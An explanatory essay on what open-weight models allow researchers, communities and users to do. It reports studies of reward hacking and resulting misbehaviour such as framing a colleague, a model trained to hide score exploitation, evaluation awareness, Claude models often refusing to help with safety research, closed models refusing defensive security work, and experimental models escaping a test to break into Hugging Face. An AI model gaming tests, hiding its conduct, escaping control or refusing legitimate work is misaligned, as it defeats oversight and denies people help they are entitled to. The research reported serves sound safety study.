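Researchers need more than an ordinary interface to study how a model produces its answers. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Someone with the model's weights can record the activations, change them while the model is running, or switch off part of the model and see how that affects the output.

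| Question | What the researcher does | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave? | Sends requests and counts the replies | An interface |
| What inside the model produces the behaviour? | Records or alters activations | The weights |
| When in training did the behaviour appear? | Compares snapshots of the model | Weights from several stages |
| Did the model copy this passage or see this test question? | Searches the training text | The training data |
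| What difference did one document make? | Repeats the training with and without it | The data in its original order, the code and a starting snapshot |

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, needs model weights for some of its own work. Its post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts among the benefits of open-weight models "certain types of safety research requiring access to model weights", including some by the institute's Model Transparency team. The same post warns that releasing a dangerous model creates a permanent risk of misuse, so the institute is hardly campaigning for openness. Its statement also leaves open whether the weights must be public, since a company could in principle share them with the institute privately.

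### Can a model notice a change to its own activity?

One line of research began with closed models and moved to open ones. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described the original experiment, on the company's Claude models, in 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses what might explain the results. The experiment has three steps:

1. Record the model's activations while it processes text about a concept, such as bread, and subtract its activations for neutral text. The difference, v, represents the concept.
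2. During a conversation, add a multiple of v to the activations h at one layer, so that they become h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.
3. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Claude models sometimes said yes and named the right concept, which Lindsey called introspection. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude. *Latent Introspection* (2026) notes that this left open whether the effect existed in other models, and reproduces the core finding in Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

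Lederman and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, ran a much larger version of the experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B at many layers and strengths, in almost 88,000 trials. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported one in any of the 80 trials without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%.

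The wrong answers were the most informative. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected. If it could partly read the injected thought, its mistakes should have been close to the truth, such as "toast" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but cannot reliably tell what it is. Lindsey had suggested such an anomaly detector as one possible explanation, and these results make it much more likely, at least for these two models.

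The effect is fragile, though. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether another model had received a thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it answered yes in 16% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real at that layer, because Qwen answered yes more often to the main question than to any of these control questions. They interpreted one of the controls differently in an earlier version of the paper, and they explain why they changed their minds. Anyone who disagrees can download both models and try other controls.

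*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), whose authors include Anthropic staff, also used open models to look for the cause. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests from Google's Gemma 3 27B, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. They suspect that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. If so, someone who could only talk to the model would badly underestimate what it can detect.

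They then used OLMo 3.1 32B to find out when the ability appears. OLMo is fully open, and its developer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, publishes snapshots from each stage of training. The model could not tell real injections from absent ones after it learned to predict text, or after it learned to imitate good answers. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the other.

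The researchers tested whether this stage was responsible by repeating it from the previous snapshot. Detections then exceeded false alarms by 14 percentage points. When they shuffled the preferences, the difference was under one point, and when they trained on the preferred answers alone, false alarms outnumbered detections. This is good evidence that the comparison between answers matters, and the researchers could get it only because the Allen Institute had published the intermediate weights. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Claude acquired the ability in the same way.

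### Repeating an Anthropic warning

AISI's Model Transparency team used open models to check a more worrying result. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on its coding tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. This cheating, called reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade a program. The AISI team wanted to study why this happens but had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so it could not tell whether the finding was general.

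In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment with two sizes of OLMo 3 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They set coding problems with three deliberate loopholes and rewarded the models for passing the tests. In one version, they described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first trained each model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described the loopholes, then set the problems without mentioning the loopholes. With OLMo, they could add these documents at the same point in training as Anthropic had, because OLMo's developers publish snapshots from before the model learns to act as an assistant.

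All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most settings. In the second version, the two OLMo models learned to cheat but the two gpt-oss models did not. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was much less consistent. One run of the smaller OLMo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one test and had an overall misalignment score of 12.8%. The larger OLMo model scored about 6% in both of its runs. Some of the smaller model's score may not come from cheating, since a comparison model given the same training without loopholes also became slightly worse behaved.

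The team also found that in two of the four models, the invented documents raised the misalignment score before any reward training began. Anthropic had not seen this rise.

These results support Anthropic's warning that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but suggest that whether it does depends heavily on the model and its training. They do not show that Anthropic was wrong about Claude, because the models, the coding tasks and parts of the training differed. Outsiders can examine the AISI team's models, documents and coding tasks, but not its exact training code, which is tied to the institute's internal systems. The team did publish its settings and a guide to repeating the work with standard tools.

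### Training one model twice

Authors and publishers often want to know whether a company trained a model on their work, and people who run benchmarks want to know the same about their test questions. A model tends to give higher probability to text it was trained on, but it also gives high probability to any text that is easy to predict. To tell which explains a high probability, a researcher needs to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that wasn't trained on the document.

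In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) at KTH in Stockholm repeated the final stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, with some of the text replaced. The Allen Institute had trained the model on 50 billion tokens in this stage and had published their exact order. The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The institute's own model served as the control.

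For each document d, they calculated how much more probable the new model found it than the control did:

gain(d) = L_new(d) − L_control(d)

where L is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives each token. They then averaged, over all pairs, the gain for the inserted document minus the gain for its partner.

For documents the model had never trained on, one exposure produced an average difference of 0.0221, meaning that training on a document once raised the probability of each token by about 2%. The partners were essential for measuring an effect this small. ArXiv papers that the researchers never inserted still gained 0.0421, mainly because the new model had trained on similar papers, so comparing the two models directly would have made it look as if the new model had trained on these papers too.

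This small effect rarely identifies a single document. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of documents absent from the training data, the main test caught only 3.8% of those that appeared in it once. A refined statistic with separate thresholds for each source caught 31%. Repetition makes detection much easier, and the researchers began to catch most papers that appeared four to eight times.

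Training on a collection of documents is easier still to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a test has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a much better chance of proving its case than someone who wrote one essay, but it needs similar documents that the model never saw and a close comparison model. The researchers needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published snapshot from before the final stage of training.

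In tests on one small model, Banaei and colleagues found that methods using only the finished model did little better than guessing. Given one document the model had been trained on and one it had not, these methods picked the right one at most 57% of the time, compared with 77% when they also used the best comparison model. Published weights are therefore of little help to authors who want to know whether a model was trained on their work, unless the developer also publishes an earlier snapshot or enough of the recipe for someone to train a comparison model. Larger models may retain more from seeing a document once.

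### Tracing words back to their source

Researchers can use a more direct method when the training data is public. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches an OLMo model's entire training text, which runs to trillions of tokens, for passages that match parts of the model's reply word for word. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for a reply of 450 tokens and then shows the documents the passages come from.

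A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that the model got them from that document, since a common phrase may appear in thousands. The tool also misses reworded copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens but often failed to rank the true source first for fragments longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks up the match.

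*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool to test whether OLMo 2 32B was copying from its training data when it made moral judgements in different languages. Little of its text matched that data. Of the tokens that did, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Some of this difference is expected, because decisions are usually much shorter than the reasoning before them. Still, the low overall match is evidence that the model was not copying moral arguments.

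Access to the training data has also cast doubt on OLMo's own test scores. The developers had worked hard to remove test questions from OLMo 3's training text, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded versions that the filters had missed. To test their effect, the researchers fine-tuned models on such rewordings. Accuracy on a reasoning test called MuSR rose by up to 22 percentage points, but scores on a comparison test stayed flat, so the models had not become better at reasoning in general. Other developers' models may well have the same problem, but outsiders can't check without access to the training data.

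Evidence that a model has memorised text is weaker when its training data is not public. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) started with ten million sentences from OLMo's training data and found 634 passages that the model reproduced. For Llama 2, whose training data Meta has not released, the researchers had to use a public collection of similar text. They could show that Llama 2 reproduced passages from it, but could not confirm that the model had trained on them.

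### What closed laboratories publish about their own models

Companies with closed models have the weights, data and computing power to study them, and some publish what they find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both for an accurate result. Leaving information out of the description makes the activation harder to rebuild.

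The method helped Anthropic find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had mistaken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led staff to training examples in which somebody had translated only the question into English. Outsiders could not have traced the same fault in Kimi K3.1 Pro, because they have its weights but not its training data. A closed company's staff can therefore investigate questions like this more easily than researchers who have only an open model's weights.

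But readers have to trust Anthropic's account of what happened inside Claude. The descriptions can include false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them with other techniques and by inspecting the training data, which outsiders cannot do. Anthropic released the training code and versions of the tool for popular open models, so other researchers can test the method on those models, but they cannot check the results for Claude.

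In an Anthropic study, teams investigated a model that the company had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic later released an open copy of the model and its data, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), so that others could try their own methods of catching it.

### Structured access

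Some outsiders can study closed models through structured access, in which a developer lets chosen people examine a model under agreed conditions without publishing its weights. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested along with three other advanced models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. The models worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI company while the researchers watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed none, but the early Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Bloom, who leads AISI's Model Transparency work, says his team also tested OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol before its release.

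Structured access has two advantages over open weights. It covers the strongest models, and it can happen before release, when the developer can still fix a problem. A regulator who wants to know whether a particular closed model is safe will learn more from a few weeks with that model than from years of work on a different one. If the access includes activations or weights, testers can also do much of what researchers do with open models.

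Giving access only to selected groups works less well for settling scientific disagreements. The developer chooses who gets access and for how long, and other scientists can't rerun a test on an early version that only one institute received. Lederman, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, didn't need permission to challenge the idea that models can read their own thoughts, and they built on code another researcher had written for open models. If Anthropic had instead given two or three chosen groups access to Claude, Lederman and Mahowald might not have been included.

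### Do findings on small models carry over?

Most outside researchers work on models far smaller than the leading closed ones, and some effects may appear only in larger models. Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. When it writes a couplet, its activations at the end of the first line already represent the word that will end the second. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce this on open models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Changing the activations affected the rhymes in a similar way, but the researchers could not find the planned word where Anthropic had found it.

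Perhaps the models were too small to plan in the same way. The original paper also left out the strength of its interventions and the baseline probabilities, so the researchers had to guess some of the settings. Meanwhile, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had repeated the finding on the much larger Opus 4.6, using a test that only Anthropic could run. They edited a description so that a planned "rabbit" became a "mouse" and turned the description back into activations, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

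A lack of money also limits this research. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reproduced the general pattern of an earlier Anthropic study, using Llama 3.1 8B and analysis tools that other groups had published, but the researchers lacked the resources to check the results as thoroughly as Anthropic had.

Researchers can sometimes measure how a finding changes with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined 15 open models with between 0.27 and 70 billion weights, looking for internal signs that a model can tell a test from real use. The signs grew with size along a regular curve. The curve gives some basis for predicting what larger models will do, but predictions for a model with trillions of weights, trained in a different way, would still be uncertain.

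The gap in size is no longer inevitable, because the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones on general tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. A well-funded university with the right hardware could do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

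### Are weights without data enough?

Weights are often enough to study how a finished model works. Lederman and Mahowald didn't need to know what Qwen was trained on to show that it could report an injected thought without identifying it. Weights are much less useful for explaining why a model turned out as it did. Researchers needed OLMo's snapshots to trace the same ability to one stage of training, and its data to find the reworded test questions.

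*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. It concedes, however, that weights alone do not let anyone repeat the training.

Good documentation can partly make up for training data that a developer cannot release. Casper and colleagues give the example of removing dangerous material before training. Some studies found that this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, while another found that it had little effect on gpt-oss. These results are hard to reconcile because developers often do not say how much material they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. A company could publish those figures at little cost and without sharing any of the text.

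For now, researchers usually have to choose between a model whose training history they can trace and one that is close to the frontier. The largest OLMo model in these studies has 32 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 90 times as many. Researchers who find a strange behaviour in Kimi can look for it in OLMo and trace it there, but the cause in Kimi may be different.

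## Do open communities gain or lose when AI joins them?

Volunteers wrote much of what language models learn from. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that early models such as Meta's LLaMA drew heavily on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. Economists call a shared resource like this a commons. Other examples are Wikipedia, open-source software, libraries of formal proofs and published lists of unsolved mathematical problems. They all depend on people who keep adding to them. AI can help those people contribute more, but it can also give them a reason to stop.

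### How a commons could run down

In 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors Kong and Ozdaglar modelled how AI could erode the knowledge it depends on. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, explain the model and criticise it. Applied to Stack Overflow, the process has five steps:

1. A programmer gets stuck and asks for help in public. Somebody answers, both of them learn something, and the exchange stays online for others.
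2. A company trains a model on millions of these exchanges.
3. The next programmer with the same problem asks the model in private.
4. Fewer questions reach the site, so fewer people practise answering them and the archive falls behind new software.
5. Later models learn from this poorer archive and give worse answers.

Each programmer is acting sensibly, because the model is quick and most of the benefit of a public answer goes to strangers. Kallel and El Louadi reduce the process to one equation:

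G_next = (1 − δ)G + λe

The stock of shared knowledge holds steady when λe = δG, where G is the stock, δ is the fraction that goes out of date in each period, e is the average effort people put into working things out for themselves, and λ is how much that effort adds to the stock. If a tenth of a steady stock goes out of date every year and people cut their effort by a quarter, the stock will eventually shrink by a quarter too, but by only 2.5% in the first year, so people might not notice for a long time. In the full model, effort can also depend on how much shared knowledge is left, and past a tipping point, the loss of knowledge reduces effort, which causes further loss. In that case, making AI more accurate helps society up to a certain level of accuracy and harms it beyond that.

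This collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves, and the original paper doesn't estimate how sharply they do. Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. OpenAI's published proofs are a counterexample, at least when mathematicians can understand them. And people who stop answering easy questions may work on harder ones instead and publish the results.

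### Stack Overflow loses its easy questions

The best-known measurement comes from a 2024 paper by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, which compared Stack Overflow with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. In the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to these comparisons. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises other research that found no such effect on Reddit, so programmers were probably not just spending less time online.

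The remaining questions are harder. Han and colleagues studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and had an AI system grade a random sample of 54,600 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects such as loops, where a large archive gave models plenty of examples to learn from. Subjects with few earlier questions made up a larger share of the total. Questions about OpenAI's programming interface, for example, rose from 0.008% to 0.15%.

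These are shares of a shrinking total, so programmers may be asking fewer hard questions too. The site enforced its ban on AI-written posts imperfectly, so AI may have helped write some of the harder questions.

Stack Overflow loses little when people stop asking the same basic questions about loops. The people who would have asked or answered them may lose more, because beginners can start helping others by answering easy questions. The evidence on this is mixed. Kallel and El Louadi cite a laboratory study in which most people who wrote an essay with a language model could not quote from it afterwards, but they consider the study weak evidence because it was small and short. They also cite a study of customer-support staff in which AI helped them resolve problems faster, and the least experienced gained most.

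Some of the missing discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi rightly point out that counts from one site can't distinguish this from a real loss of knowledge. But programmers searching the web can't read those chats and wikis, so the effect on the public archive is much the same either way.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost readers, though people disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, cites an outside estimate that monthly visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. Its writer thinks AI has sped up the decline but doubts that it is the main cause,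 because younger people scroll through fragments instead of searching for articles.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolated the effect of Google's AI summaries on visits to Wikipedia. Google began showing these summaries above search results to all its American users in May 2024, but not by default in Germany or France until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the researchers compared search visits to English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, using about half a million pairs for each language. English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German ones and by 4.82% relative to French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

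The effect on searches that produced a summary was probably larger, since many of these readers never saw one. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure. Summaries don't hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention another study in which comments on Reddit increased, and suggest this may be because Google's summaries often link to Reddit.

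The Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. So far there is less evidence for this than for the loss of readers. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia. After ChatGPT appeared, edits to pages about the site's policies and projects fell by 22% relative to edits to articles, and edits to the discussions of those pages fell by 25%. These were one-off drops that did not change the long-term trends. The number of newcomers on article discussion pages rose by 43.5% relative to the number editing articles.

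But Reeves and colleagues used article editing as their baseline, so they would have missed a decline that affected the whole site equally. If AI does drive volunteers away, Wikipedia would struggle to absorb the loss, because editing had already peaked around 2007 and the most active 1% of editors were doing a growing share of the work in most of the areas they studied.

Bots, including those that collect text for AI companies, viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to Pew. In its annual plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation describes falling readership and rising bot traffic as a lasting structural change.

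### Will mathematicians stop sharing problems?

Mathematicians share questions as well as answers. Good open problems help others decide where to look, and one of moderate difficulty can start a student's career. On 8 September, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned on social media that this tradition is at risk. He argued that finding a promising problem is now the scarce part of research. Even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured. Researchers may respond by keeping their best ideas to themselves, which he thinks would reverse centuries of open science.

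He had a recent example, since OpenAI had started its own search after hearing rumours. In an interview reported in EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026), Tao said that the October release disrupted some junior researchers' projects and that mathematicians working on overlapping problems had no advance notice. He explained that students and postdoctoral researchers use moderately hard problems to develop expertise and show what they can do.

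Tristan Buckmaster, whose work on the Euler equations came out the night before OpenAI's announcement, is more concerned about unpublished ideas. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026), he argues that because today's graduate students and postdocs will shape the field, established mathematicians have a duty to protect their ideas and recognise their contributions. He accuses AI companies of exploiting unpublished work, private notes and grant applications while competing against their own customers with models the public cannot use. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work early, but students cannot check what happens to a half-finished idea after they type it into a company's chatbot.

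Other mathematicians are less worried. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the tone of responses on mathematics blogs generally positive. Buckmaster himself is hopeful about the long run. He notes that chess engines gave players worldwide access to top-level preparation, and he expects computing on the scale of OpenAI's search to become much cheaper.

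Juhász is right that a problem has no value just because it is unsolved. But a doctoral student needs a new result to graduate, and this becomes harder if a company can solve hundreds of suitable problems in a day. Tao's warning is a prediction about how people will react, and he gives no count of problems that mathematicians have already held back. Still, the incentive he describes is real, and early-career researchers have the strongest reason to act on it.

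### Where AI has helped people build together

r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers, exists because of AI. For *Open AI in the Wild*, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. Members liked the control that local models gave them. One had seen a company's unannounced update break their software, and another used a local model in therapy work to protect patients' privacy. Many also wanted models without safety filters, which they considered paternalistic. They worried little about misuse, arguing that there would be bad actors whether or not open models existed.

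Members also gave good reasons for using closed models. These were usually more capable, often handled languages other than English better, and needed no complicated installation. Costs varied a lot with the task. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it paid for itself.

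The forum works best when somebody shares unfinished work. One member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM and its method, but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared compressed copies. When one person tested how much compression damages a model, others added their own results. After updates to a popular program for running models kept breaking people's setups, an experienced member made a more stable version.

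This resembles the public problem-solving that Stack Overflow is losing. It probably happens here for the same reason that questions about OpenAI's interface increased on Stack Overflow. Models know little about new tools, so people still have to ask one another. The study may make the forum look more cooperative than it is, because the researchers chose the posts with the most comments. Projects that nobody helped with would rarely have been included.

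Proof libraries have a different advantage because Lean checks every proof automatically, so mathematicians don't need to know or trust whoever wrote it. *Making Mathematics Open Source* (ACM at Illinois, 2025) points out that this opens mathematics to software engineers and to people without a traditional academic background. AI speeds up the slowest part of the work, writing every step in a formal language, as it did with the Navier–Stokes proof. People still have to check the formal statement of each theorem and decide whether it belongs in the library.

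AI may also help newcomers to Wikipedia. Research that Reeves and colleagues cite found that language models made it easier to start editing but raised the standard expected of contributions. Unlike a Lean proof, a Wikipedia article needs a person to check whether its sources support it.

Open-source software is somewhere in between, because automated tests catch some faults but a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to decide whether new code is safe and worth keeping. An AI tool can write a convincing bug report in seconds, and the maintainer may need hours to discover that the bug doesn't exist. The same tool can also find and repair real faults. Whether a project gains depends mostly on how much the sender checks the tool's output before submitting it. In 2025 *Beyond Code* reported no known earlier study of how AI affects knowledge sharing among open-source developers, so the evidence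 here is much thinner than for Stack Overflow.

### Would open models do the same damage?

Buckmaster's answer to the companies includes independently funded open-source models, according to Alonso's *Review of «Mathematics is a subject for the young»* (2026). These models would solve only some of the problems above.

| Problem | Closed model | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
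| People stop asking questions in public | Yes, and the company may keep the conversation | Yes, and nobody else sees the conversation |
| Private ideas reach a competitor | Possible | Not through the model |
| Somebody else solves a published problem first | Yes, especially a company with a stronger unreleased model | Yes, and many more people can try |
| Volunteers receive too much AI-written work | Yes | Yes, and no company can close the sender's account |
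| Data collection burdens public websites | Yes | Yes, if the developer collects data the same way |

Openness helps most with unpublished ideas, which a student can explore with a model running on a university computer without telling any company. But a student who rents access to one of the largest open-weight models has to trust whoever runs it.

A programmer who gets a private answer from an open model such as Kimi adds no more to Stack Overflow's public archive than one who asks ChatGPT. But OpenAI may learn from the ChatGPT conversation, if its terms allow this, and r/LocalLLaMA members envied the amount of user data it collects. That data could help closed models widen their lead over open ones as the public archive ages.

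Open models could make Tao's problem worse, because anyone with enough computing power could race to solve a published question, but the person who posed it would have the same model and a head start. Tao also complains that companies don't disclose their failures, so nobody knows which problems are still hard for AI. Mathematicians could test an open model on a list of problems and publish every failure, although a company's unreleased model might still solve those problems.

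### Disclosure, credit and consent

Some communities have banned AI-written contributions. Stack Overflow did so with a temporary policy on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release (cited in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, 2026). English Wikipedia's editors argued for much longer before deciding to block such content in March 2026. If people obey a ban, it can spare volunteers from checking large amounts of plausible text, though it cannot bring back people who have stopped visiting.

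Disclosure is a milder rule. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require a detailed account of how authors used AI. In his own essay, he discloses that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples, search for legal precedents, check facts and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. Reviewers can use a note like this to see where to look for mistakes, but it depends on honesty and doesn't reduce the number of papers they have to check. A software project could go further and ask contributors to show that they have reproduced a bug before reporting it, which would move some of the work back to the contributors.

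Credit matters more for Tao's concern. In the Leiden Declaration, mathematicians from 15 universities asked who deserves credit for an AI-generated proof and who is responsible for its errors, according to the University of Edinburgh. Buckmaster, in Alonso's summary, wants to reward exposition, collaboration and new methods instead of speed. If promising problems are now scarce, universities could also reward the people who pose them, whether a person or an AI solves them. That would give researchers a reason to publish questions early. It would do little for Stack Overflow, because most people who ask questions there just want their program to work.

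Consent rules protect private material. SAIR's promise to train on users' data only with their explicit permission would meet Buckmaster's main objection, and a closed company could make the same promise. Consent rules help Wikipedia much less because its licence already lets anyone reuse the articles. The Wikimedia Foundation instead charges large users such as Google and Meta and slows some of the programs that copy its pages, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). The payments can cover servers and staff and make up for lost donations, but volunteers still have to write the articles.

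Kallel and El Louadi would rather collect and check more of what people learn than deliberately keep AI less accurate, a remedy suggested by the original model that they consider politically unrealistic. In their equation, this means raising λ, so that more of people's private effort reaches the public. For example, a programmer who solves a new problem with a chatbot could test the solution and post a short explanation in their own words. Most people won't bother unless the site makes this easy or somebody thanks them, as r/LocalLLaMA's members often do.

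## Who controls AI when anyone can download the weights?

A business that builds on a closed model has to accept the developer's decisions about prices, permitted uses and when to retire the model. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the model makes many of these decisions. Supporters argue that publishing weights can therefore stop a few companies from controlling AI.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good (*Media Monitor*, 13 October 2026). Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can be shut out. Published weights fit this description because a million people can copy Kimi K3.1 Pro without using it up, although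 the chips that run it are not a public good.

### What users gain

A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. It can also fine-tune the model on local medical terms, or on a language that large companies have no commercial reason to support. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes people who built AI for needs like these. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand makes speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a phone model that works offline. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

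Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for openness and chose these examples to support it. The Māori project complicates the argument, though, because the communities that gave the recordings kept control of them through a licence that limits what others can do with them.

Users can keep an open-weight model after its developer's plans change. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and has since moved away from open releases, but researchers such as Lederman and Mahowald can still experiment on the model. When a company retires a closed model, its customers have to switch to another one.

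Developers of closed models also decide which requests their models refuse. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, which refused because the work looked like hacking, so they used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) uses the incident to argue for open weights. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, a company that develops open models. The developer of a closed model could make an exception for verified defenders, but it would still decide who qualified.

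### How concentrated is the market?

Kostanyan's main evidence of concentration is that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of language models through programming interfaces in working products. This estimate comes from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so benefits if the leading closed companies look dominant. Reflection also benefits if that dominance looks alarming.

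Newer figures from a different group of customers show a different pattern. OpenRouter runs a marketplace where software developers can use models from dozens of companies through one interface. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026.

| On OpenRouter | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models' share of tokens | 31% | 78% |
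| Average price per million paid tokens | $0.88 | $0.14 |
| AI agents' share of tokens | 19% | 79% |
| Companies running models for customers | 78 | 131 |

Closed models still accounted for almost three-quarters of the money spent, so their average token cost roughly seven to ten times as much as an open-weight model's. Part of this difference reflects what customers use the models for, since they may save the expensive ones for hard problems.

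Token counts also exaggerate how many people have switched. An agent sends its earlier instructions and files back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, agents accounted for 79% of the tokens but only 21% of the requests. A few heavy users can change the totals a lot by moving their agents to a cheap open-weight model.

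OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall in prices to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). It attributes another 33% to the reuse of stored input, which costs less than processing it again, and 16% to a rise in the share of input, which is cheaper than output.

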